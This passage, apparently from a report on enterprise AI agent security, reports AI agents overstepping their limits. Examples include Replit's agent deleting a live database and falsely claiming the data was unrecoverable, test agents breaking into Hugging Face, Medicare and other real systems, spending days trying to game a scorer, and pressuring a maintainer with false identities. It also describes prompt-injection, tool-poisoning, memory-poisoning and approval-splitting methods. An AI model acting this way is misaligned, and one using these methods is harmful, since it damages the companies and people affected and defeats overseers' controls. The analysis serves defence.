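If the agent makes 40 payments a day for three days, the daily limit caps the company's loss at $60,000. Without that limit, the loss could reach $600,000, because the agent can make many payments that each stay under the per-payment limit. The agent can pay only approved vendors, but one of them may be dishonest, and a fraudster may already have changed another's bank details. The agent could also leak any confidential document it can read, since it can send replies without approval.

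The agent can pay out at most $20,000 a day before a manager has to decide. However, it could send every vendor's bank details and contract prices in a single email without anyone's approval, and the company could not get that information back. For many companies, this email would be the maximum completed effect, and a review of payment limits would not reveal it.

### The lethal trifecta

The agent needs one tool to read the records and another to email them, so a company that approves tools one at a time can miss the danger. OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination, and cites access to sensitive data plus external sending as one combination that can leak data.

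Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, gives a simple test for such combinations in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warns against letting one agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an outsider's text can make it find private data and send it to the outsider. The table applies the test to the invoice agent.

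| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the accounts mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Look up vendor records | Yes | No | No |
| Search purchase orders and contracts | Yes | No | No |
| Open web links | No | Yes | Yes, in the address it requests |
| Reply to vendors | No | No | Yes, in the message |
| Request payments | No | No | Yes, in the reference the payee sees |

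None of the six tools completes the trifecta alone, but five of the 15 possible pairs do. The mailbox completes it with web links, replies or payments, and web links complete it with either vendor records or purchase orders. A reviewer does not have to examine every pair to find out whether the agent as a whole is exposed. If $c(t)$ is the set of properties marked "yes" for tool $t$, the agent has the full trifecta when

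$$\bigcup_{t} c(t) = \{\text{private data},\ \text{untrusted content},\ \text{way out}\}$$

If the company removed web links, data from the mailbox could still leave through replies and payments. An invoice agent without a mailbox is not much use, so the company could instead restrict both channels. For example, the reply tool could send only standard messages to the address in the vendor record, and software could fill in the payment reference from the invoice number.

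The result can also change when the tools stay the same. If the company lets vendors edit their own records through a website, those records become untrusted content as well as private data. Pairing vendor records with either replies or payments then completes the trifecta, which raises the number of dangerous pairs to seven.

Willison's test has two gaps. First, data can leave through something other than a tool, such as the automatically loaded image in EchoLeak. Second, the test covers data theft but not other harmful actions. To make an agent pay a false invoice, a fraudster needs untrusted content and the payment tool, but no private data.

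Willison also wrote in June 2025 that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent with all three properties. The newest models are harder to trick, but his advice to avoid the combination still makes sense because it does not depend on the model resisting attacks. He considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security.

### One connector with all three properties

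A single connector can supply all three parts of the trifecta. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this with the official connector for GitHub, a service where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository.

Invariant Labs, a security company, set up a test account with several private repositories and a public one, and planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. When the account's user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent read the planted text, collected information from the private repositories and published it in the public one as a pull request (a proposed code change). The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

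heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach private information because it worked through the user's account. The connector's code had no flaw. The attacker was allowed to file an issue but not to read the private repositories. The agent was allowed to do both, which made it a confused deputy.

Claude Desktop, the application in the test, asks users to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs reports that many users choose "Always Allow" instead, though it gives no figure. It recommends a rule, enforced by software it sells, that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also block legitimate work across repositories. A credential valid only for the public repository would also have prevented the leak.

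The demonstration used test accounts and a model from early 2025. It shows what the permissions allowed but provides little evidence of how often the attack would work against current models.

### Hostile descriptions and changed tools

In the GitHub case, the attacker wrote an issue, and the tools themselves were not malicious. A connector's developer can attack more directly, because MCP puts the developer's text into the agent's context.

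The harness first requests a list of tools from each connector. For every tool, the connector returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists the parameters and the type of value each accepts. A tool for finding purchase orders might have the description "Search purchase orders by vendor and date" and a schema with two fields. The harness places this information in the context so that the model can choose which tool to call and how. A tool's description can therefore influence the model even if the model never calls that tool.

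In a tool poisoning attack, a tool's developer hides instructions for the model in the tool's description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reports an experiment with Cursor, a coding agent, and a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read files holding login details and pass their contents as an extra parameter, and Cursor's agent did so. The user had to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the parameters in full.

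The previous revision of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2025), already required users' consent before any tool call and warned that tools amount to arbitrary code execution. But consent offers little protection when users can't see what they are approving. The July 2026 revision says applications should show users a tool's inputs before calling the connector, to prevent data theft.

Invariant Labs also connected Cursor to a trusted email connector and a malicious one. The malicious connector again offered a tool for adding numbers, but the tool's description contained false instructions about the trusted email tool. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had specified another recipient. The agent did not have to call the malicious tool, so a log of tool calls would have listed only the trusted one. Willison connects such attacks to the confused deputy problem,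 since models tend to accept any text that sounds convincing.

A developer can also change a harmless tool's description after a customer has approved it. MCP allows the list of tools to change, and a connector that supports notifications should announce the change, but a malicious developer can leave the announcement out. Invariant Labs therefore recommends pinning, in which the customer's software stores a digital fingerprint of the approved version and rejects anything that does not match. Pinning a description does not guarantee that the code behind it stays the same, especially when the connector runs on someone else's server.

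The current specification requires clients to treat annotations, which are optional notes about a tool's behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule is hard to apply to tool descriptions, because a model has to follow a tool's description to use it. Christodorescu and colleagues compare the problem to web pages that load code from other sites. Browsers can identify where the code came from, restrict what it can read and check that nobody has altered it. Agents have no equally reliable way to track the source of an instruction or limit its influence.

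### The counterfeit email connector

In September 2025, a counterfeit connector stole email without using any hidden instructions. Postmark, which delivers email for other businesses, had an official connector on GitHub called postmark-mcp. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a developer copied it and published the copy under the same name on npm, a public registry of software packages. According to Postmark, the developer built trust over 15 versions before version 1.0.16 began secretly blind-copying users' emails to an outside address.

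Koi, the security company that found the package, traced the copying to one added line of code. When the agent called the connector to send an email, the connector added the extra recipient without exposing the change to the model, and confirmed that the email had been sent. A person approving the call would have seen only the intended recipient. Defences against prompt injection would not have helped, because the attack did not depend on misleading the model. A list of approved destinations would probably have failed too, since the copies appear to have gone through Postmark's own service.

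Koi estimates that the package affected about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls this a guess, and one company can download the same package many times.

Koi also warns about tools that are harmless for months before turning malicious. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates this package's first upload to September 15 and its malicious version to September 17, so the 15 harmless versions spanned only about two days.

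Pinning an earlier version would have kept out the added line, but the customer would still have been running an impostor's software. Checking Postmark's documentation would have been a better safeguard, since the company had not published its connector on npm before the incident. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove the copies already installed. Postmark told users to remove the package, search their email logs and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email.

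OpenAI advises companies to keep an inventory of approved tools, recording each one's owner and expected effect, and to block any newly added action until the owner has reviewed it. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* cites a 2026 Cisco report in which only 29% of organisations said they were prepared to secure the agents they were deploying.

### When a parameter becomes code

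A legitimate tool can also be dangerous if it uses the values the model gives it without checking them. In May, Microsoft (2026) described two such flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. Its own researchers found the flaws and demonstrated the attacks.

The first flaw, CVE-2026-26030, affected a feature for searching data held in the program's memory. Microsoft's researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the search tool with "Paris" as the city, and the framework inserted that word into a line of Python code and ran the line. Someone who could influence the city value through prompt injection could add their own code. The framework's developers had tried to prevent this by blocking a list of dangerous terms, but the list was incomplete. With a single prompt, the researchers started a program on the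 computer running the agent.

The CVE Program's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. An agent was vulnerable only if it used this search feature in its default configuration and an attacker had a way to influence its input. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixed the flaw by permitting only certain safe operations and functions and restricting the names the code can use.

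The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was in the version of Semantic Kernel for .NET, Microsoft's software development platform. The framework let agents run code in a sandbox, an isolated cloud environment, and had a function that copied files from the sandbox to the computer running the agent. Only the developer's own software should have used that function, but a mistaken label in the code made it available to the model as a tool. The model could then choose where to save a file, and nothing checked the location.

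An injected instruction could make the agent create a harmful program inside the sandbox, where it could not affect the company's computer. The copying tool could then place the program where Windows would run it the next time the user signed in. The attack needs both tools, which is another reason to assess tools together. The trifecta test would miss this flaw because exploiting it requires neither private data nor a way to send data out.

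Microsoft removed the label in version 1.71.0, so the model can no longer call the function. It also added a check that restricts where developers' own software can save files. A related function for copying files into the sandbox had accepted any file on the computer, including ones containing credentials. The protection Microsoft added there is off unless a developer turns it on.

As with SQL injection, programmers could fix these flaws with ordinary code because they were in the tools, not the model. The model may still pass on a hostile value, but the repaired search feature no longer runs it as code. Microsoft advises developers to treat every tool parameter the model can influence as if an attacker had chosen it. For the invoice agent, that includes search terms and file names as well as amounts and account numbers.

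Other frameworks have had similar problems. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, an open-source interface for building prototype agents, that could let a single web page run code on the computer hosting the agent.

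## Long tasks: errors, overreach and runaway cost

An agent can cause harm even when nobody has planted an instruction or tampered with a tool, and the risk grows as the task gets longer.

### How an agent turns a goal into steps

Suppose the finance manager tells the invoice agent to clear every overdue invoice by Friday. The agent has to work out the steps to reach this goal. Its model writes a plan to list the overdue invoices, match each one to a purchase order, check the bank details and request payment. After each tool result, the model either continues with the plan or changes it.

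Most changes come after an obstacle. Say the payment system rejects a payment because somebody has locked the vendor's record. The agent could report the problem and move on to the next invoice, or, if its permissions allow, create a second record for the same vendor and pay through that. Its context contains the goal and the deadline, but probably not the reason for the lock, which may be that a colleague suspects fraud.

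An agent may infer permission from its goal ("every invoice" must include this one), from a tool accepting its request, or from a message that resembles approval. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wrote in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on another company's systems. It paused until another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated the post as authorisation and continued, although no person had approved anything.

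### When permitted steps add up to an unauthorised result

Take the earlier limits of $5,000 per payment and $20,000 a day. If the agent has to pay a $12,000 invoice by Friday and the manager who approves larger payments is on holiday, it could request three payments of $4,000. Let $x_1, x_2, x_3$ be the payments, $L$ the limit per payment and $D$ the daily limit. The system checks that

$$x_i \le L \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i x_i \le D$$

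Both conditions hold. But the company wanted a manager to approve any invoice above $L$, and the three payments together exceed that limit:

$$\sum_i x_i = 12{,}000 > L = 5{,}000$$

Employees also split purchases to avoid approval, and the usual remedy works for agents too. The payment system can add up all payments for the same invoice. But the agent might then use its email tool to ask the vendor to reissue the bill as three smaller invoices. Each new rule closes one route, and the company has to think of the others before the agent finds them. Estimates of an agent's blast radius therefore need to include sequences of permitted actions.

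### How errors compound

A long task can also fail through ordinary mistakes. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent and nothing corrects an error, the probability that all $n$ steps succeed is

$$P(\text{no errors}) = p^n$$

At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$). The figure falls below half at 69 steps. To complete 50 steps without an error 95% of the time, the agent needs about 99.9% reliability per step.

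Errors are rarely independent, though. One badly scanned invoice can cause a wrong amount, a wrong purchase order and a wrong payment in the same run, while hundreds of clean invoices cause no errors. With an average error rate of 1% per step, the share of 50-step runs without an error can be anywhere from 50%, if no run contains more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs. A company therefore can't work out how often whole tasks will succeed from a vendor's figure for reliability per step.

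Checking and recovery can improve these odds considerably. If a check catches and repairs a share $c$ of errors before they affect later steps, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{no uncorrected errors}) = \left[1-(1-p)(1-c)\right]^n$$

The table gives the results for a reliability of 99% per step, again assuming independence.

| Share of errors repaired | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 61% | 13% |
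| 50% | 78% | 37% |
| 80% | 90% | 67% |
| 95% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that notices a mistaken database search can run it again, but it can't undo a payment to the wrong account by trying again. The check has to come before the payment and use a source other than the agent's own context. A model that rereads its notes may accept the same wrong account number twice, whereas comparing the number with the vendor record would expose the error.

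An agent can cause new errors when it tries to recover from a failure. If a payment request times out, the agent may send it again even if the first one went through. A payment system that checks invoice numbers can reject the duplicate.

### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put this at about 12 hours of human work for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally. The test contained few very long tasks, and METR often had to estimate how long a person would need for them.

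METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

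Few companies would accept an agent that fails half the time. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour of work, a model with a 50% horizon of $h$ hours completes a task of $t$ hours with probability

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

With $h = 12$, the model would succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. At the ends of the confidence interval, the task length for 99% success would be about five minutes and about an hour. Constant risk is a simplification, not METR's own model, but it shows how much shorter tasks must be when a company needs high reliability.

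Agents succeed less often on real work than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

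Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overestimate the length of real tasks agents can handle, because benchmarks favour work that a computer can grade. In the invoice agent's work, software can verify that two account numbers match, but deciding whether a renewal counts as a new commitment takes judgement.

### A deleted production database

The best-known case of overreach in ordinary use happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with the coding agent on Replit, a programming platform. By his account, he had told the agent to change nothing without his approval. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with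 the platform's rollback feature.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin's freeze had existed only as text in the agent's context, and the agent still had enough access to the database to delete everything. The false claim about recovery was a separate error, and a user who believed it might have lost the data for good.

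The case shows that an agent can destroy a customer's live data even when no attacker is involved. It is one user's experience with a 2025 product, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and had no permission to use the internet, but some got online, communicated with one another and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. At Hugging Face, they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

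Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and its staff linked the two events the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found they had already been revoked. An internal team had already seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

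The agents were trying to pass the test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) says the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. According to OpenAI, this could not have improved their scores because its version of the program did not run the check they were trying to pass.

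Impossible tasks seem to have contributed a great deal. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that agents using more reasoning effort pursued riskier strategies. It now trains its models to report when a task is impossible, which gives them a way to stop.

After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused some training. It also began requiring automated monitoring of reasoning traces whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools. In November, California's attorney general sued the company. The lawsuit cites at least 80 incidents and accuses OpenAI of testing without adequate safeguards, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI rejects the accusation of systematic neglect.

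### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to find information about public medical spending, in what ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes as an internal test. The agent visited a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent bypassed the restrictions. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

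The agent obtained aggregate health statistics, internal file names, and parts of the site's program files and settings. It also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and the Australian government described the impact as relatively minor.

Documents reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI took 83 days after the breach to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the site. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face break-in. It did not email the agency until September 10, and it used a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. The agency read the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the site offline.

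OpenAI executive Jason Kwon later agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australian ministers had said in September that the agents' contacts with three other websites looked normal. By the time of the inquiry, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it not public, on at least five Australian government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

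### Anthropic's three affected organisations

The Hugging Face disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to systems at three organisations in total.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of one company's live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published software that ran on 15 real computers, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model compromised a third organisation's application.

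Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests. The models therefore had some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise, but they responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but concluded that it was in a simulation. The internal model stopped when it concluded that the target was real, although Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner.

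Anthropic sees a possible improvement in newer models but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't confirm it. The targets differed between tests, as did the evidence that they were real, so the models never faced the same decision.

Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and identified the three incidents, the earliest from April, on July 24. It told the organisations on July 27. By the time it published its account, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic has since promised more continuous monitoring of its tests and closer checks on outside firms.

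Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A company can't use this rate to estimate the risk from its own agent, because in most of those runs Claude had no realistic chance of attacking a real organisation by mistake.

### The UK's 122 test runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a higher rate in a smaller set of tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. In ten of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 attempts.

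In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project and used false identities to pressure one of its maintainers. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system on July 28, three days after the behaviour began. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI then worked with GitHub, the platform involved, to remove what the agent had left behind, and contacted the people affected. It is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

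AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from a closed environment. It also had not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had the information they needed to solve the task as intended.

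### Findings since October 2026

In a later experiment, in October, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task. It asked them to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to stop. About 40 agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which draws on a BleepingComputer report. Epoch noticed the activity and set up a test address and a message line for the agents. In three hours it recorded 36,411 requests and 487 messages.

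Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not independently confirm this. The experiment supports OpenAI's and AISI's suspicion that impossible tasks encourage overreach. However, the agents were also told never to give up, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that instruction from that of the task. A manager who writes "do whatever it takes" may be giving a milder version of the same instruction.

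On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent whose context had been reset wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. The agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may have come from training meant to make models resist prompt injection, but is not sure.

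The total number of such incidents is unclear. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, far more than the 80 in the California lawsuit. The numbers can't be compared directly, because one count may include every suspicious action in a test while another includes only confirmed access to an outside system.

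### What these cases show about enterprise risk

The developers and AISI were mostly testing what the models could do, often without the protections that customers normally have. The table lists the main differences from an ordinary deployment and what a company can still learn from each case.

| Case | Conditions | What a company can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | A customer's live application | An instruction to change nothing does not remove the ability to delete |
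| Hugging Face | Reduced safeguards, hacking tasks, very high reasoning effort | Agents may keep looking for a way around a control when a task is impossible |
| Medicare | Internal agent without the usual safeguards, ordinary research task | An agent may bypass a refusal even when its task has nothing to do with hacking |
| Anthropic's tests | No misuse filters or live monitoring, false information about the environment | An agent can cause harm because someone described its environment wrongly |
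| AISI's tests | Misuse filters off, open internet, some faulty instructions | Internet access meant for downloading tools can also reach real people |

The Medicare case is the most relevant of the developers' cases for most companies, because many employees ask agents to find statistics and few ask them to break into software. Its main weakness as evidence is that OpenAI used an internal agent with fewer safeguards than its public products.

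The missing safeguards could make a large difference. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests after the July incident and found that ChatGPT's production harness and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. But a company that connects a model to its own harness does not automatically get the same protection and would have to test its own configuration. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, but gives no measurement.

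Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on AI, concluded after the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures that two cases do not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical. The later cases are stronger evidence that the risk is real than that an industry pattern exists, since most of them again come from tests. They also show that overreach by agents can harm companies that deploy none, as happened to several of the affected organisations.

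Several banks now restrict their AI agents' credentials and how long the agents can keep working, according to unnamed sources cited in Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). The article says that all major US banks use agents and that no bank has reported being affected by an incident of this kind.

### Loops and reasoning costs

An agent that cannot finish a task may keep trying, and the company pays for every attempt. It might repeat a failing search, undo and redo the same change, or pass a question back and forth with another agent. Each step can look reasonable on its own, so the loop may continue until it reaches a limit.

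The cost of a loop can grow faster than the number of steps. Suppose each step adds $d$ tokens to the context and the harness sends the whole context to the model every time. After $n$ steps, the model has read

$$d + 2d + \cdots + nd = \frac{d\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads all earlier text at every step, it reads about 1.3 million tokens over 50 steps and about 125 million over 500, almost 100 times as much. Bills usually grow more slowly, because providers often charge less for repeated text and a harness may shorten old material.

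A runaway agent can also disable a service that other people need. In early July 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents made so many requests to an internal service for distributing software that it stopped working. The outage would have affected anyone who relied on that service, including people who had never used the agents.

Reasoning adds a cost even when the agent takes no extra actions. If a company makes $N$ requests, each using $r$ reasoning tokens at a price of $q$ dollars per million, it pays

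$$C = \frac{N r q}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

At $20 per million tokens, a request that uses 2,000 reasoning tokens costs $0.04 in reasoning, and 100,000 such requests cost $4,000. If something makes the model use ten times as many reasoning tokens, the bill rises to $40,000 for the same number of answers.

An outsider can cause such an increase deliberately. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar and colleagues placed decoy puzzles in text that reasoning models would retrieve to answer a question. The models used tokens on the puzzles and still answered the user's question correctly. Across three of OpenAI's early reasoning models and DeepSeek R1, the largest increases in reasoning were 18-fold on one set of questions and 46-fold on another.

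These are maximum increases for old models, so they are a poor guide to the average effect on a current product. The method still poses a problem for filters, because a puzzle contains no request to steal data or break a rule. Users also have no reason to complain if they receive a correct answer, unless they notice a delay.

The damage depends on how many requests include the hostile text. If a share $f$ of requests includes it and each of those uses $m$ times the normal number of reasoning tokens, the new cost is

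$$C' = C\,(1-f+fm)$$

One hostile invoice would cost the company very little. If the attacker reaches 5% of requests and makes the model reason ten times as long on each, the bill rises from $4,000 to $5,800. To raise it to $40,000, the attacker would have to affect every request, for example through a document the agent consults each time.

OpenAI calculates that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent services a day in October 2026, at the prices it charges customers, up 62% from September. For researchers at the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000, up 105%. Legitimate spending can therefore differ tenfold between two users or double within a month. An alert based only on an unusually large bill could miss an attack or interrupt valuable work.

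A limit on tokens or running time for each task would cap the loss, whatever its cause. It might also reduce overreach, because OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident took greater risks as they used more reasoning effort. But a strict limit can stop an agent halfway through a difficult but legitimate task, perhaps after it has paid some invoices and before it has recorded the payments.

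## Memory and messages between agents

Most of the attacks described so far end with the task, because the next task starts with a fresh context. But an agent with memory keeps text from one task and reads it in another, and agents that work together pass text to each other. A sentence in an attacker's email can therefore influence a payment weeks later, or reach an agent that never received the email.

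### How an agent remembers

Using a language model does not change the model, so an agent remembers only what its harness stores. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's short-term context from its long-term stores, which need their own rules on retention and access. These stores may hold notes the model wrote, summaries of finished tasks, or searchable documents.

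Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two functions:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t) \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Here $t$ counts whole tasks. Before task $t$ starts, $\rho$ searches the memory $M_{t-1}$ for text relevant to the request $x_t$, and the harness adds the result $c_t$ to the context. When the task ends, $U$ updates the memory from $\tau_t$, the record of what the agent read, wrote and did. That record includes emails from outsiders, so an outsider's claim can enter memory as easily as an employee's.

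Some products let the model decide what to save to memory, while others run a separate program that monitors the conversation. Products also differ in how they retrieve memories. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents and found Hermes much easier to poison than OpenClaw. Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) whenever a session begins, so a poisoned entry re-enters the context without any search.

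### From one invoice to a later payment

Suppose a fraudster emails the invoice agent a small bill in the name of Hartwell, a real supplier. In the bill, the fraudster claims that the accounts team has confirmed a new bank account for Hartwell. The agent finds no matching purchase order and correctly refuses to pay. But when the harness summarises the task, it stores "Hartwell: accounts team confirmed new bank account" along with the account number. The summary leaves out that the only source was an unverified email.

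Three weeks later, Hartwell sends a genuine invoice for $4,800. The memory search finds the note, and the agent requests payment to the fraudster's account. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit. Anyone who checks what the agent received that day will find a real invoice and the company's own notes.

A payment tool that takes the account number from the vendor record would still stop this fraud. Without such a tool, the attack succeeds with probability

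$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

### What a controlled study found

Yang and colleagues measured all three stages in five open-source memory systems. Their attacker could add text to one tool result, once, and had no access to the memory, the user's requests or any later task. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, then continued with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Before the attack, another model had refined the attacker's text by testing versions against each memory system in a separate environment.

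The table gives the results for this improved text. The first four columns of figures come from 93 sequences of 3 to 35 related tasks. The last column comes from a test that was harder for the attacker, with more varied tasks and a memory that already held about 50 harmless conversations.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed in later tasks | Followed at least once per sequence | Followed at least once, with long history |
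|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% | 45% |

The injected text affected 15% to 46% of the sequences even when nobody had improved it. A conventional injection test stops when the task ends, so it would have missed much of the danger. With Graphiti, the agent obeyed the improved text during the original task in only 4% of sequences, but obeyed it later in 30%.

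The long-history column probably better represents an agent that has worked for months. Such an agent may retrieve harmless memories instead of the poisoned one, which in Letta stopped the attack completely. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an earlier attack's reported storage rate of over 95% came largely from idealised conditions. Yang and colleagues used simulated tasks, tested no defences, and relied on GPT-5.6 Luna to judge the results.

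A fraudster only needs the memory to surface in relevant tasks, though. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested six models against an attacker who controlled only a document the user opened. Once stored, false memories meant to change an agent's actions surfaced for 94% to 98% of requests on a related topic and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. Over the whole attack, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 3% to 66% of related tasks and at most 5% of unrelated ones. The Hartwell note would surface when a Hartwell invoice arrives.

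### A memory flaw in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps notes in files named MEMORY.md on the user's computer. Cisco found that the version it examined loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, where the model treated them as trusted instructions.

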